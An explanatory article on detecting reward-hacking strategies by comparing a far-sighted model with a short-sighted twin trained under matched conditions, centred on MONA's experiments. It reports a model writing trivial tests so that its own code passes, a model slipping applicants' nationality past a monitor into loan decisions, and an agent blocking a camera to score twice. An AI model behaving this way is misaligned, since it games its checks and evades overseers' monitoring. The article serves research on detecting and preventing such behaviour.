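# Training short-sighted twin models to detect strategies learned for a delayed payoff

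## What is a delayed-payoff strategy, and why train a short-sighted twin to find one?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high numbers more likely. Developers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models that now work as agents on computers. A system trained this way can learn to accept a loss now for a gain several steps later. Developers usually want this, but sometimes the gain comes from something they would have ruled out had they noticed it.

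*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, describes a small grid world where an agent can learn a delayed-payoff strategy. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it loses a little time but can then score twice. One way to look for this kind of behaviour is to train a second model under the same conditions, except that later rewards cannot reinforce earlier actions, and then compare the two models.

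### The basic terms

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats its subject as a framework for making a sequence of decisions when consequences are delayed and information is limited. A *state* is the situation in which the system has to act. For a language model, it is the text so far. An *action* is what the system does next, such as making a move, sending a message or running a command. The *reward* is the number the system receives after an action. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When a neural network is used as the policy, the policy and the model are the same thing. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end.

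Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights, data order and sampling. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually end in somewhat different policies.

Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the return from step t is

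G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when an interaction has no fixed end. It can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues at each step. With probability 1 − γ, the interaction stops and no later rewards arrive.

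Practitioners use 1/(1 − γ) as a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead matter under a discount factor γ. The rule comes from the fact that a constant reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ) after discounting. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10, the same as ten undiscounted steps would bring (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). With γ = 0.99 the rule gives about 100 steps (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The figure is rough. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight, so a large enough reward can matter from much further away.

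The *optimisation horizon* is how many steps ahead a reward can be and still reinforce the present action. Under a discount factor γ, rewards count for gradually less the further ahead they are. At γ = 0, the horizon is a single step, and only the action's own reward counts. Developers can also set a hard cut-off, beyond which rewards don't count at all. In either case, the horizon is a setting of the training algorithm. The finished model retains the behaviour that training reinforced under that setting, but it need not contain the number itself.

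### A worked example

Suppose an action gives a model a reward of −1 now and +3 after three more steps. If the model skips the action, it gets 0 at both points, and the rest of the episode is the same either way. With discount factor γ, taking the action changes the return by −1 + 3γ³, which is positive only if γ is above the cube root of one third, about 0.69.

| Discount factor γ | Rule-of-thumb horizon | Present worth of the later 3 | Net worth of the action |
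|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 steps | 1.029 | +0.029 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.187 | +1.187 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 2.911 | +1.911 |

A model trained at γ = 0.5 should skip the action, and a model trained at γ = 0.99 should learn it. The survival reading leads to the same conclusion. At γ = 0.5, the interaction has a one-in-eight chance of lasting until the reward of 3 arrives, so the expected reward is 3/8, which is less than the loss of 1.

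The threshold of 0.69 depends on the numbers in the example. For a cost c and a payoff b that arrives k steps later, the threshold is (c/b) raised to the power 1/k. With a payoff of 10 instead of 3, it drops to about 0.46, and the model trained at γ = 0.5 should then learn the action too. So anyone who lowers γ to exclude a later payoff needs some idea of how large and how far off that payoff might be, unless they set γ to 0.

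*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) works through two similar choices. The first is between an immediate reward of 10 and a distant jackpot. The jackpot is worth 5.12 at a discount factor of γ = 0.4, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 131.22 at γ = 0.9, so the better choice changes only once as γ rises. The second is between an immediate 10 and a risky branch with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The risky branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A learner should therefore take it at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.1 or γ = 0.99. Shortening the horizon can thus add behaviour as well as remove it, because a short-sighted learner may pursue a gain when it heavily discounts the loss that follows.

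### What counts as a delayed-payoff strategy

A *delayed-payoff strategy* is behaviour that training reinforced because it raised later reward, even though it lowered immediate reward or added none. The early action that makes the later reward possible is the *set-up action*. In the worked example, it is the action that lowers immediate reward by 1. In the grid world, it is pushing a box in front of the camera.

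The definition covers good strategies as well as bad ones. Top players thought the Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol was a blunder, and they understood how strong it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues focus on a narrower class, which they call multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and in which at least two steps were jointly necessary for that return but not enough individually. Deception may work similarly. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on short-sighted AI systems, suggests viewing it as sacrificing reward now for reward later.

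The issue has become more practical as AI agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. A time horizon measures ability and has no direct connection to the optimisation horizon used in training, but longer tasks have more steps, and so more places where an early action can be rewarded late.

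An action that earns reward immediately and happens to help later can look like a delayed-payoff strategy without being one. If the action in the worked example earned 0.5 immediately instead of losing 1, and still led to the later 3, every learner would have a reason to take it, including one at γ = 0. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a short-sighted learner can find the set-up for a longer reward hack "by accident" in this way. They consider this much less dangerous than training that optimises for such a hack, which is a judgement about how rare these coincidences are outside toy problems.

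A model may also have had the habit before this training began. In another of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In one run the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the penalty, so training rewarded such mentions. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still left nationality out, and the researchers think it probably had this tendency from the start. An observer who saw only the correctly configured run would naturally have credited the penalty for the omission.

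### Why one trained model is not enough

Anyone with a log of the rewards can check whether an action reduced the immediate reward and whether a later reward followed. It is harder to check whether the model learned the action because of that later reward, since this depends on what happened during training, and several training histories could have produced the same behaviour.

A video game called Invest shows how misleading the behaviour can be. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) trained five agents on it from different seeds. The player can give points to one of three bankers and get more back after a delay. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock, the red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. All five agents learned to give points to the green banker, which is a real set-up action. They then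 ran to a far corner of the board and waited there until the points came back.

The corner had no effect on the payment, and an agent that stayed beside the banker could have reinvested sooner. The researchers found that the walk took about as long as the delay. They concluded that the agents had learned to associate the reward with paying the banker and then touching the far tile. On video, both actions come before every payout, so a viewer could easily mistake the walk for part of a plan.

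Training a matched twin tests whether a later reward caused a model to learn an earlier action. The *far-sighted twin* is trained so that later rewards reinforce earlier actions. The *myopic twin* is trained under the same conditions, except that later rewards reinforce earlier actions less or not at all. If the set-up action becomes common in the far-sighted twin and stays rare in the myopic one, the later reward is the most likely cause. An action that is rewarded immediately should appear in both twins, as should a habit already present in the starting model. Farquhar and colleagues used this logic when they gave two models exactly the same supervision but let rewards from the end of the episode reinforce actions at the beginning in only one of them.

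The idea of separating learners by how they respond to a delayed reward is older than that. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) used a small environment in which an agent can take a modest reward at any time or wait N steps for a very large one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) turned a similar choice into a pass-or-fail test. One action always raises the current reward and lowers the next, and a learner trained at γ = 0 passes if it consistently takes that action.

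In Invest, a myopic twin would presumably learn to avoid the immediate penalty by never paying a banker. No payout would then follow the walk to the corner, so the walk should not appear either. Comparing the two models would link the whole routine to the later reward, but it would not show that the payment alone caused the payout. Testing that would require blocking the path to the corner and checking whether the money still arrived.

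The same game shows that finding no difference between the twins is only weak evidence that there was no incentive to use a delayed-payoff strategy. Early in training, the agents paid all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the penalties and stopped paying the blue banker first, then the red, then the green. Later they went back to regularly paying only the green banker. The red and blue bankers also returned more than they took, yet none of the five agents settled on using them. A far-sighted twin can fail to find a delayed-payoff strategy that would have raised its return, and it will then look like the short-sighted twin.

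"Myopic" here describes how a model was trained. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which is reasoning that ignores later reward, and says that the training is not sufficient to produce the cognition. In the essay's example, pressing a button gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. Ordinary training does not carry reward between episodes, even at γ = 0.99, so it would give neither twin a reason to avoid the button. Comparing the twins can reveal the effect of a delayed payoff only if the payoff falls within the same episode.

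### Changing the horizon changes other things too

Ideally the twins would differ only in whether the later payoff could shape what they learned, but the horizon also affects how well a model learns the task as a whole. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, at ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. The agents did best with a horizon of about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together, and about 32 steps when they were more spread out. The task has nothing like a set-up action that gives up reward now for a later payoff, yet two agents with different discount factors could still behave differently simply because one had learned to forage better.

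Other factors can also create a difference between the twins that the later payoff did not cause, or hide one that it did. A twin that skips the set-up action seldom reaches the states where the payoff lies, so the two models learn from different experience. A lower discount factor can make the learned policy simpler, the same amount of training can leave one twin further along than the other, and two seeds can produce different behaviour by chance. Attributing a difference to the payoff therefore requires *control arms*, extra sets of training runs that each rule out one rival explanation.

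## How is the short-sighted twin made, and what must stay the same?

Reinforcement learning for language models relies mostly on *policy-gradient* methods. These make an action more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is how much better the expected return is after that action than after the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, split the advantage by delay:

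A = e(0) + γ·e(1) + γ²·e(2) + …

Here e(k) is the action's effect on the expected reward k steps later. The set-up action from the worked example lowers the reward by 1 now and raises it by 3 three steps later. For a policy that almost never takes this action, e(0) is about −1, e(3) is about 3 and the other terms are zero. The advantage is therefore −1 + 3γ³, the same sum as before.

A developer can stop the later reward of 3 from reinforcing the action by lowering γ, ignoring all rewards beyond a fixed delay, ending the episode before the 3 arrives, or changing e(3) itself so that the 3 comes at another time or regardless of the action. Each method can make the advantage negative in this example, but they have different side effects, and a small change to the task is enough to make their results differ.

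### Lowering the discount factor

This is the simplest change, because only one number differs between the twins. Episodes are still full length, and the environment and rewards are unchanged.

A lower γ reduces the weight of every later reward, including the ones the developer wants the model to pursue. A large enough delayed payoff can still influence what the twin learns unless γ is 0.

Lowering the discount factor γ also changes the scale of the returns used in training. A reward of 1 at each of 100 steps adds up to 100 at γ = 1 but only about 2 at γ = 0.5. Unless the code rescales advantages, the same learning rate can change the twins' weights at quite different speeds.

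### Cutting off the horizon after M steps

A hard cut-off, which Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, gives rewards within the next M steps their normal weight and ignores the rest.

In a small environment, a developer can make the short-sighted twin with value iteration, a method that computes the best achievable return from every state. Every state starts with a value of 0. Each update then replaces a state's value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the next state's value. After M updates, the values cover M rewards, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Setting M to 1 counts only the immediate reward, and setting it to the full episode length gives ordinary training.

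In the worked example, the payoff is the fourth reward, counting the set-up action's own reward as the first. With M = 3 the action is worth −1, and with M = 4 it is worth +2. Even a payoff of 1,000 would not change the value at M = 3, so the developer needs to know how far off the payoff is but not how large it is.

For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues let the model play full episodes, then split each recording into single-step episodes before the policy-gradient update. Late states therefore stay in the training data, but only an action's own reward reinforces it.

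The researchers also add an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. For a fair comparison, both twins must get the same approval reward, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. When the researchers computed approval by having a frozen model finish the task, the later outcome shaped the early action again.

Cut-offs longer than one step are harder to interpret. If M = 4, the reward at step 4 reinforces the action at step 1, and rewards up to step 7 reinforce the action at step 4. The reward at step 7 can therefore change what the model does at step 4, which changes the reward that reinforces the action at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this coupling to be less harmful than ordinary long-horizon training, but say its effects are hard to predict.

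A longer cut-off doesn't always bring more reward either. In a small decision problem they give, an agent with a one-step horizon happens to take the best path and earns 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91.

### Shortening the episodes

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) develops the interpretation of γ as the chance that the episode continues at each step. A developer might therefore get the same twin by lowering γ or by ending episodes at random.

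Discounting with γ = 0.5 and ending episodes with probability one half at each step give the same values but different training data. With discounting, episodes run to full length, so every episode with the set-up action reaches the payoff. With random endings, only one in eight does, and the model gets little practice in the later part of the task, including at things unrelated to the set-up action.

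Another problem with a fixed time limit is that it runs from the start of the episode, not from each action. In a ten-step episode, a set-up action at step 1 pays off at step 4 and is worth its full +2. The same action at step 8 would pay off at step 11, after the episode has ended, so it is worth −1. To exclude the payoff for an action available at step 1, the developer would have to cut episodes to three steps.

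Short episodes can also teach a model to time its actions to the end of the episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which an agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump leads to a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every further step, so an agent that knows how much time is left should wait and jump at the last moment. In a simulated hopping task, a robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. If one twin has shorter episodes, this kind of behaviour will appear at different steps in the two models, even when neither has learned a set-up action.

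### Moving the payoff

The developer can instead leave the training horizon alone and change when the environment pays. There are three useful versions.

The first is to give the reward of 3 immediately. The set-up action is then worth +2 to every learner, including one with γ = 0. If the myopic twin still doesn't learn it, the delay was not its only obstacle. It may also rarely try the action.

The second is to delay the payoff of 3 further. At γ = 0.9, the action is worth about +0.05 with a ten-step delay and −0.06 with an eleven-step delay, so a far-sighted twin should no longer learn it once the delay reaches about eleven steps. At γ = 1, a longer delay doesn't change the action's worth as long as the payoff still falls within the episode.

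The third is to give the reward of 3 at the usual time whether or not the model took the action. This makes e(3) zero, so the action is worth −1 at any horizon. If the model keeps taking it, the cause must be something other than the delayed reward.

These versions all alter the reward signal. If the payoff is given early, the model receives it in a different state and may associate it with different cues. Giving the payoff unconditionally raises the total reward. The developer can avoid this by giving it at random, at the same rate the far-sighted twin used to earn it.

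Sometimes the developer also has to change the environment. In the camera grid world, the developer would have to let the episode continue after the first box even when the camera has a clear view, so that the second point doesn't depend on the set-up action.

### The same action under each change

The table shows the net worth of the set-up action when the model can take it at the first step of an episode. Discounting is off (γ = 1) unless the row gives another value.

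| Training arrangement | Later payoff of 3 | Later payoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full-length training | +2 | +9 |
| γ = 0.5 | −0.625 | +0.25 |
| γ = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cut-off at M = 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Cut-off at M = 4 | +2 | +9 |
| Episodes of 3 steps | −1 | −1 |
| Episodes of 10 steps | +2 | +9 |
| Payoff paid immediately, γ = 0 | +2 | +9 |
| Payoff paid regardless of the action | −1 | −1 |

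Rows with the same numbers still describe different twins. A model trained with a cut-off at M = 3 still plays the late part of the task and learns from the rewards there, whereas one trained on three-step episodes never sees that part. A model trained with an unconditional payment can still learn every other delayed-payoff strategy in the environment.

Lowering γ or cutting off the horizon can reveal a strategy nobody had thought of, because it weakens or removes many delayed payoffs at once. Moving a payoff gives more direct evidence about a particular strategy, but the developer must already suspect that strategy.

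### Three traps in the code

The first problem is that most code leaves out a discount. The exact formula for improving the discounted return uses γ to discount the rewards that follow an action, and it also multiplies the whole update for the action at step t by γ^t, where the first step is t = 0. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed eight algorithms in a popular code library and found that all eight omit the γ^t factor. Only one of the eight original papers mentions the omission. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons for it.

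Leaving out the outer factor is useful for a myopic twin. At γ = 0 that factor is zero at every step except the first, so the exact formula would train only the first action of each episode. At γ = 0.5 the tenth action would have a weight of about 0.002.

But Nota and Thomas prove that the update resulting from this omission need not be the gradient of any objective, and they give an example at γ = 0 where it fails badly. In the first state, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives −1. In the second state, A gives −2 but leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to a later reward of −100. A single parameter sets the probability of A in both states.

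Immediate rewards push this parameter towards B in the second state twice as hard as towards A in the first, so the model learns to always choose B. It loses 1 in the first state, where even a short-sighted learner should have earned 1, and it scores −99 overall.

A far-sighted twin would choose A in the first state, so the two models would differ there even though A pays off immediately. Neural networks also share parameters between states, so a similar spillover could occur in practice. But the proof covers only the basic update, and Nota and Thomas warn against applying it directly to more complex algorithms.

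The second trap concerns time limits. Many algorithms train a *value function* alongside the policy, which predicts the return from each state. When an episode reaches its time limit, the code can count future rewards as zero or add the predicted value of the last state, which is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues recommend using zero if the limit is part of the task, and bootstrapping if it exists only to make training convenient.

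A developer who makes a short-sighted twin by shortening episodes has to count any reward after the cutoff as zero. Bootstrapping instead adds a prediction of that later reward, so the model still learns from what is expected to happen after the time limit. Pardo and colleagues used bootstrapping to train a hopping robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

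They also recommend including the remaining time in the model's input when the limit is part of the task. Without it, the same state sometimes leads to more reward and sometimes to a sudden end, and the model can't tell which to expect. In their robot experiments, leaving it out hurt performance more at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.99. A far-sighted twin could therefore perform worse than a myopic one for reasons unrelated to a set-up action.

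The third trap is a setting called λ, which looks like a second discount factor. Schulman and colleagues estimate the advantage from one-step prediction errors:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

V(t) is the predicted return from the state at step t. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the rule-of-thumb horizon for these errors is about 17 steps, compared with 100 for γ alone.

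Early in training, lowering λ acts like shortening the horizon. Suppose V is still 0 everywhere, γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The set-up action then gets an advantage of −1 + 3 × 0.5³ = −0.625, the same as with γ = 0.5. Once the value function predicts the reward of 3, V(t+1) is 3 and the first error alone is −1 + 3 = +2. Lowering λ therefore delays the learning of a set-up action but doesn't remove the incentive for it, so a run that stops early could look short-sighted.

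### Tokens, turns and a single final score

For a language model, a step can be one token (a word or piece of a word) or one turn (a complete response or tool call). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to actions, describes a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn.

A discount factor means little for a language model unless the developer also states the unit it applies to, such as a token or a turn. A factor of 0.99 per token would shrink a reward one turn away to about two billionths of its value. A factor of 0.95 per turn would leave the first turn with about 4% of the final reward.

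*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount factor of 1 between tokens and 0.95 between turns. For a twin comparison, the turn is usually the more natural step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward or a response from the environment. A twin with a one-turn horizon can still learn any strategy that fits inside one response, and a response may be thousands of tokens long.

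Most agent training also provides very few rewards. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the agent receives a single reward, at the end. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) states that training signals for such agents almost always take this form. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In effect, γ is 1, and the final score reinforces the first turn as strongly as the last.

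Setting γ to 0 between turns would then leave every turn except the last without reward. The twins would differ in almost everything, so the developer would learn little about a particular set-up action by comparing them. To avoid this, the developer needs to score individual turns and give those scores to both models.

Setting γ slightly below 1 also has the side effect of favouring shorter answers. If a correct answer earns 1 at the end and takes n tokens, its discounted reward is γ to the power n − 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a small penalty per token and uses it to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. It also shows that too low a γ can favour shorter but less accurate behaviour. A twin trained this way might skip a set-up action just because it adds length.

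Splitting an episode into turns doesn't by itself make training short-sighted. Chen and colleagues describe a common baseline that copies the whole episode's reward onto the end of the response in each turn, then computes advantages separately within each response. The final outcome therefore still reinforces every turn.

Setting only the turn discount to 0 would not make their own method fully myopic, because it also adjusts credit between tokens using a second set of value estimates, which are trained on rewards from later turns.

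### What must match

Apart from the intended change in horizon, the developer should check the following before comparing the twins:

- Start both from the same weights and use the same prompts. If the algorithm has a value function, give both twins the same fresh one, because a value function from a far-sighted run already reflects later rewards.
- Use the same data order and the same set of seeds. Farquhar and colleagues note that running on parallel hardware adds further randomness, so even two runs with the same settings and seed can differ.
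- Keep the environment, episode length, time limits and definition of a step the same, unless one of these is the intended change. If one twin can see how much time is left, the other should too.
- Give both twins every reward signal, including approval scores, penalties and formatting rewards. Only the distance that a reward can reach back should differ.
- Use the same learning algorithm, including λ, the outer discount, the rescaling of advantages and the handling of time limits.
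- Keep the amount of training comparable. Ayoub and colleagues gave their discounted models extra attempts per task, because shorter answers would otherwise have meant fewer training tokens.
- Spend the same effort on tuning each twin. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings under which both methods worked, without tuning for a particular result. Samiei and colleagues repeated their foraging comparison with several learning rates and found the same pattern.
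- Choose which saved version of each model to compare by a rule fixed in advance. Picking the myopic version with the highest full-episode return would favour one that had stumbled on the set-up action, so the later payoff would influence the result through the selection.

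## What happened when models were trained with and without the later payoff?

Farquhar and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent of a twin comparison. They built three tasks in which an agent could gain from a delayed-payoff strategy that its developers would not want, then trained far-sighted and myopic agents on each. In all three, the far-sighted agents learned the unwanted strategy and the myopic agents did not. In a fourth task, which they left out of their main results, both kinds of agent learned to behave the same way.

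### How a myopic agent can learn a useful plan

An agent that learns only from immediate reward would be poor at most long tasks, because the early steps often earn nothing. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gets around this by adding the approval reward, so that the agent's reward at each step is

r(MONA) = r(I) + r(A)

Here r(I) is the immediate reward from the environment, and r(A) is the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness. Training maximises their sum for the current step only, as if γ were 0. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, describes this as optimising actions according to whether a human thinks they are generally good.

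In the worked example, the set-up action gives a reward of −1 now and +3 after three steps. Suppose the overseer expects the later gain, is happy with how the agent would earn it, and adds an approval reward of 3. The immediate reward is then +2, and the myopic twin learns the action. If the overseer sees no point in the action and gives no approval, the immediate reward stays at −1 and the myopic twin skips it.

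When both twins get the same approval reward, plans that the overseer understands and likes should appear in both models. The remaining differences should come mostly from strategies the overseer did not foresee or did not want.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent does at least as well as an expert, as measured by the reward, if the approval r(A) equals the return the expert would go on to earn after the action. But if the expert exploits a flaw in that reward, the myopic agent would learn to exploit it too from approval based on the expert's returns.

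Good approval rewards also take work to build. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that accurate step-level rewards require domain expertise and careful annotation, and that each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Writing tests, then code

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output that a correct function should return. It then wrote the function. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

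A fixed language model scored the tests on whether each input was valid and each output correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code then received a score equal to the fraction it passed of the tests that the trained model had written, minus 0.002 per character. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.

Both twins received both scores, but the code score reinforced both the tests and the code in the far-sighted twin and only the code in the myopic twin. The researchers trained each twin with ten seeds.

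The far-sighted twin ended with a higher measured reward than the myopic twin, but its code did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

Both twins improved over the first 300 to 400 training steps, but by then the far-sighted twin's tests were narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the myopic twin also tried whole sentences.

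By about step 500, the far-sighted twin was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its function then returned the input unchanged and passed every test. For the same task, the myopic twin called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the far-sighted twin did something even simpler. It repeated one test ten times and wrote code that always returned the same value.

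The trivial tests were valid and correct, so they could earn full marks at the first step. Their advantage over other tests came only later, when the model wrote the code. The myopic twin therefore had little reason to prefer them, though it also had no clear reason to avoid them. The researchers confirmed that both twins tried strategies of this kind during training, so lack of exposure does not explain why the myopic twin didn't learn the strategy.

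The result is harder to interpret because the prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. The researchers added this because Gemini was already good at such problems, and training would otherwise not have improved its performance. With an ordinary prompt, still only the far-sighted twin learned the unwanted strategy, but the myopic twin learned nothing new at all.

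The myopic twin may therefore have improved partly by recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed. The difference in test-writing is harder to explain this way, since both twins had the same prompt. However, the researchers think the prompt subtly affected exploration, because earlier training had shaped exploration less heavily than other behaviour.

### Deciding on loans

The second experiment used the loan task, in which the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. The researchers generated the applications and marked each one for acceptance if income exceeded expenses and for rejection otherwise. They then flipped 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant marked for acceptance Welsh and every other applicant English.

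Cash flow therefore matched the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality 100%. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a higher average meant that information about nationality was affecting the decisions.

Over five seeds, the myopic twin scored close to 0.4 and the far-sighted twin scored higher. The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1 for both twins, so checking only the monitor's scores would have revealed no meaningful difference between them.

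The researchers then swapped each applicant's nationality and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. This would lower the reward from +1 to −1 for a model that decided entirely by nationality and leave it unchanged for one that ignored nationality. The far-sighted twin's reward dropped sharply, while the myopic twin's barely changed. The far-sighted twin's summaries had come to carry information about nationality, and its decisions depended on that information.

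Swapping nationality affects the finished model's decisions, but only the twin comparison shows that the model learned to pass nationality on when the reward for the decision could reinforce the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the two steps had to work together. They gave each twin's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, which made the decision instead. The myopic twin lost about half of its reward, because it had learned to decide well from neutral summaries and the frozen model had not.

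The far-sighted twin lost little early in training, but by the end it lost about as much as the myopic twin. The researchers conclude that the far-sighted twin first learned to write summaries that swayed an untrained decision-maker, and later learned a better strategy that needed both steps. Both count as delayed-payoff strategies, because the reward for the summary came from the later decision.

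### Blocking the camera

Two-step tasks allow only two horizons, so the researchers used the camera grid world to study longer ones. It has 16 squares and two boxes, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Pushing in a second box adds 1 point and each extra step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera would lower the total reward only if it took more than 100 extra steps. A learner with a full horizon and γ = 1 should therefore block the camera whenever there is time to push in both boxes.

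The researchers based the approval reward on an ideal reward that gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. They found the best policy for this ideal reward and used its expected future return as approval. They then used value iteration to train agents with horizons from 1 step to the full 50.

The agents behaved in one of three ways: they failed to get a box into the hole, pushed in one box as intended, or blocked the camera so they could push in both. With accurate approval, a one-step agent behaved as intended, and reward hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents performed well at some horizons without any hacking.

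They also removed approval. This tests the horizon more cleanly, because the agents then have the same reward and differ only in how far ahead they count it. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. A one-step agent usually counts only the 0.01 penalty for moving, since the point for a box is several moves away.

A one-step twin without approval would therefore not block the camera, but it would rarely push in a box either, so we could learn little about the later payoff from its failure to block. A more informative myopic twin would have a horizon long enough to push in one box but too short to benefit from blocking the camera first.

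The gap between those two horizons depends on the strategy. In another version of the task, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with small neural networks and PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, averaging ten runs for each kind of training. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and the myopic version learned to push in a single box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the results that the researchers released:

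| Final behaviour | Far-sighted agent | Myopic agent with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath, an independent researcher, took these figures from saved data and did not repeat the full PPO runs, so the figures confirm only what the original runs found. Heath did rerun the value-iteration version from the public code.

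Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run with this approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and did neither in the rest.

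That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one seed. Heath attributes the result mainly to too little training and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A myopic twin in this condition would appear free of unwanted strategies only because it couldn't do the task.

### The auction task, where the twins did not differ

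In the fourth task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a limit price for each auction, and if it won, it earned the difference between that limit and the price it paid. The researchers set the limits so that each agent had the higher one in exactly half of the auctions.

They expected myopic agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to start low and bid up to their limits, and far-sighted agents to discover that they could take turns. In each auction, the agent with the higher limit could win for almost nothing, and both would earn more over the whole episode.

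The myopic agents bid to their limits, as expected. The far-sighted agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards rose sharply when they coordinated, but they never settled on any of these strategies. They ended up bidding to their limits too.

Farquhar and colleagues blame the training setup, which had two agents learning at once and much longer episodes than the other language-model tasks. As in Invest, there was an incentive to use the strategy, but training did not converge on it.

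An incentive can also go undetected because of the starting model. In early versions of the coding task, that model was so unlikely to try reward hacking that both twins learned safe behaviour.

### What the researchers conclude, and what they leave open

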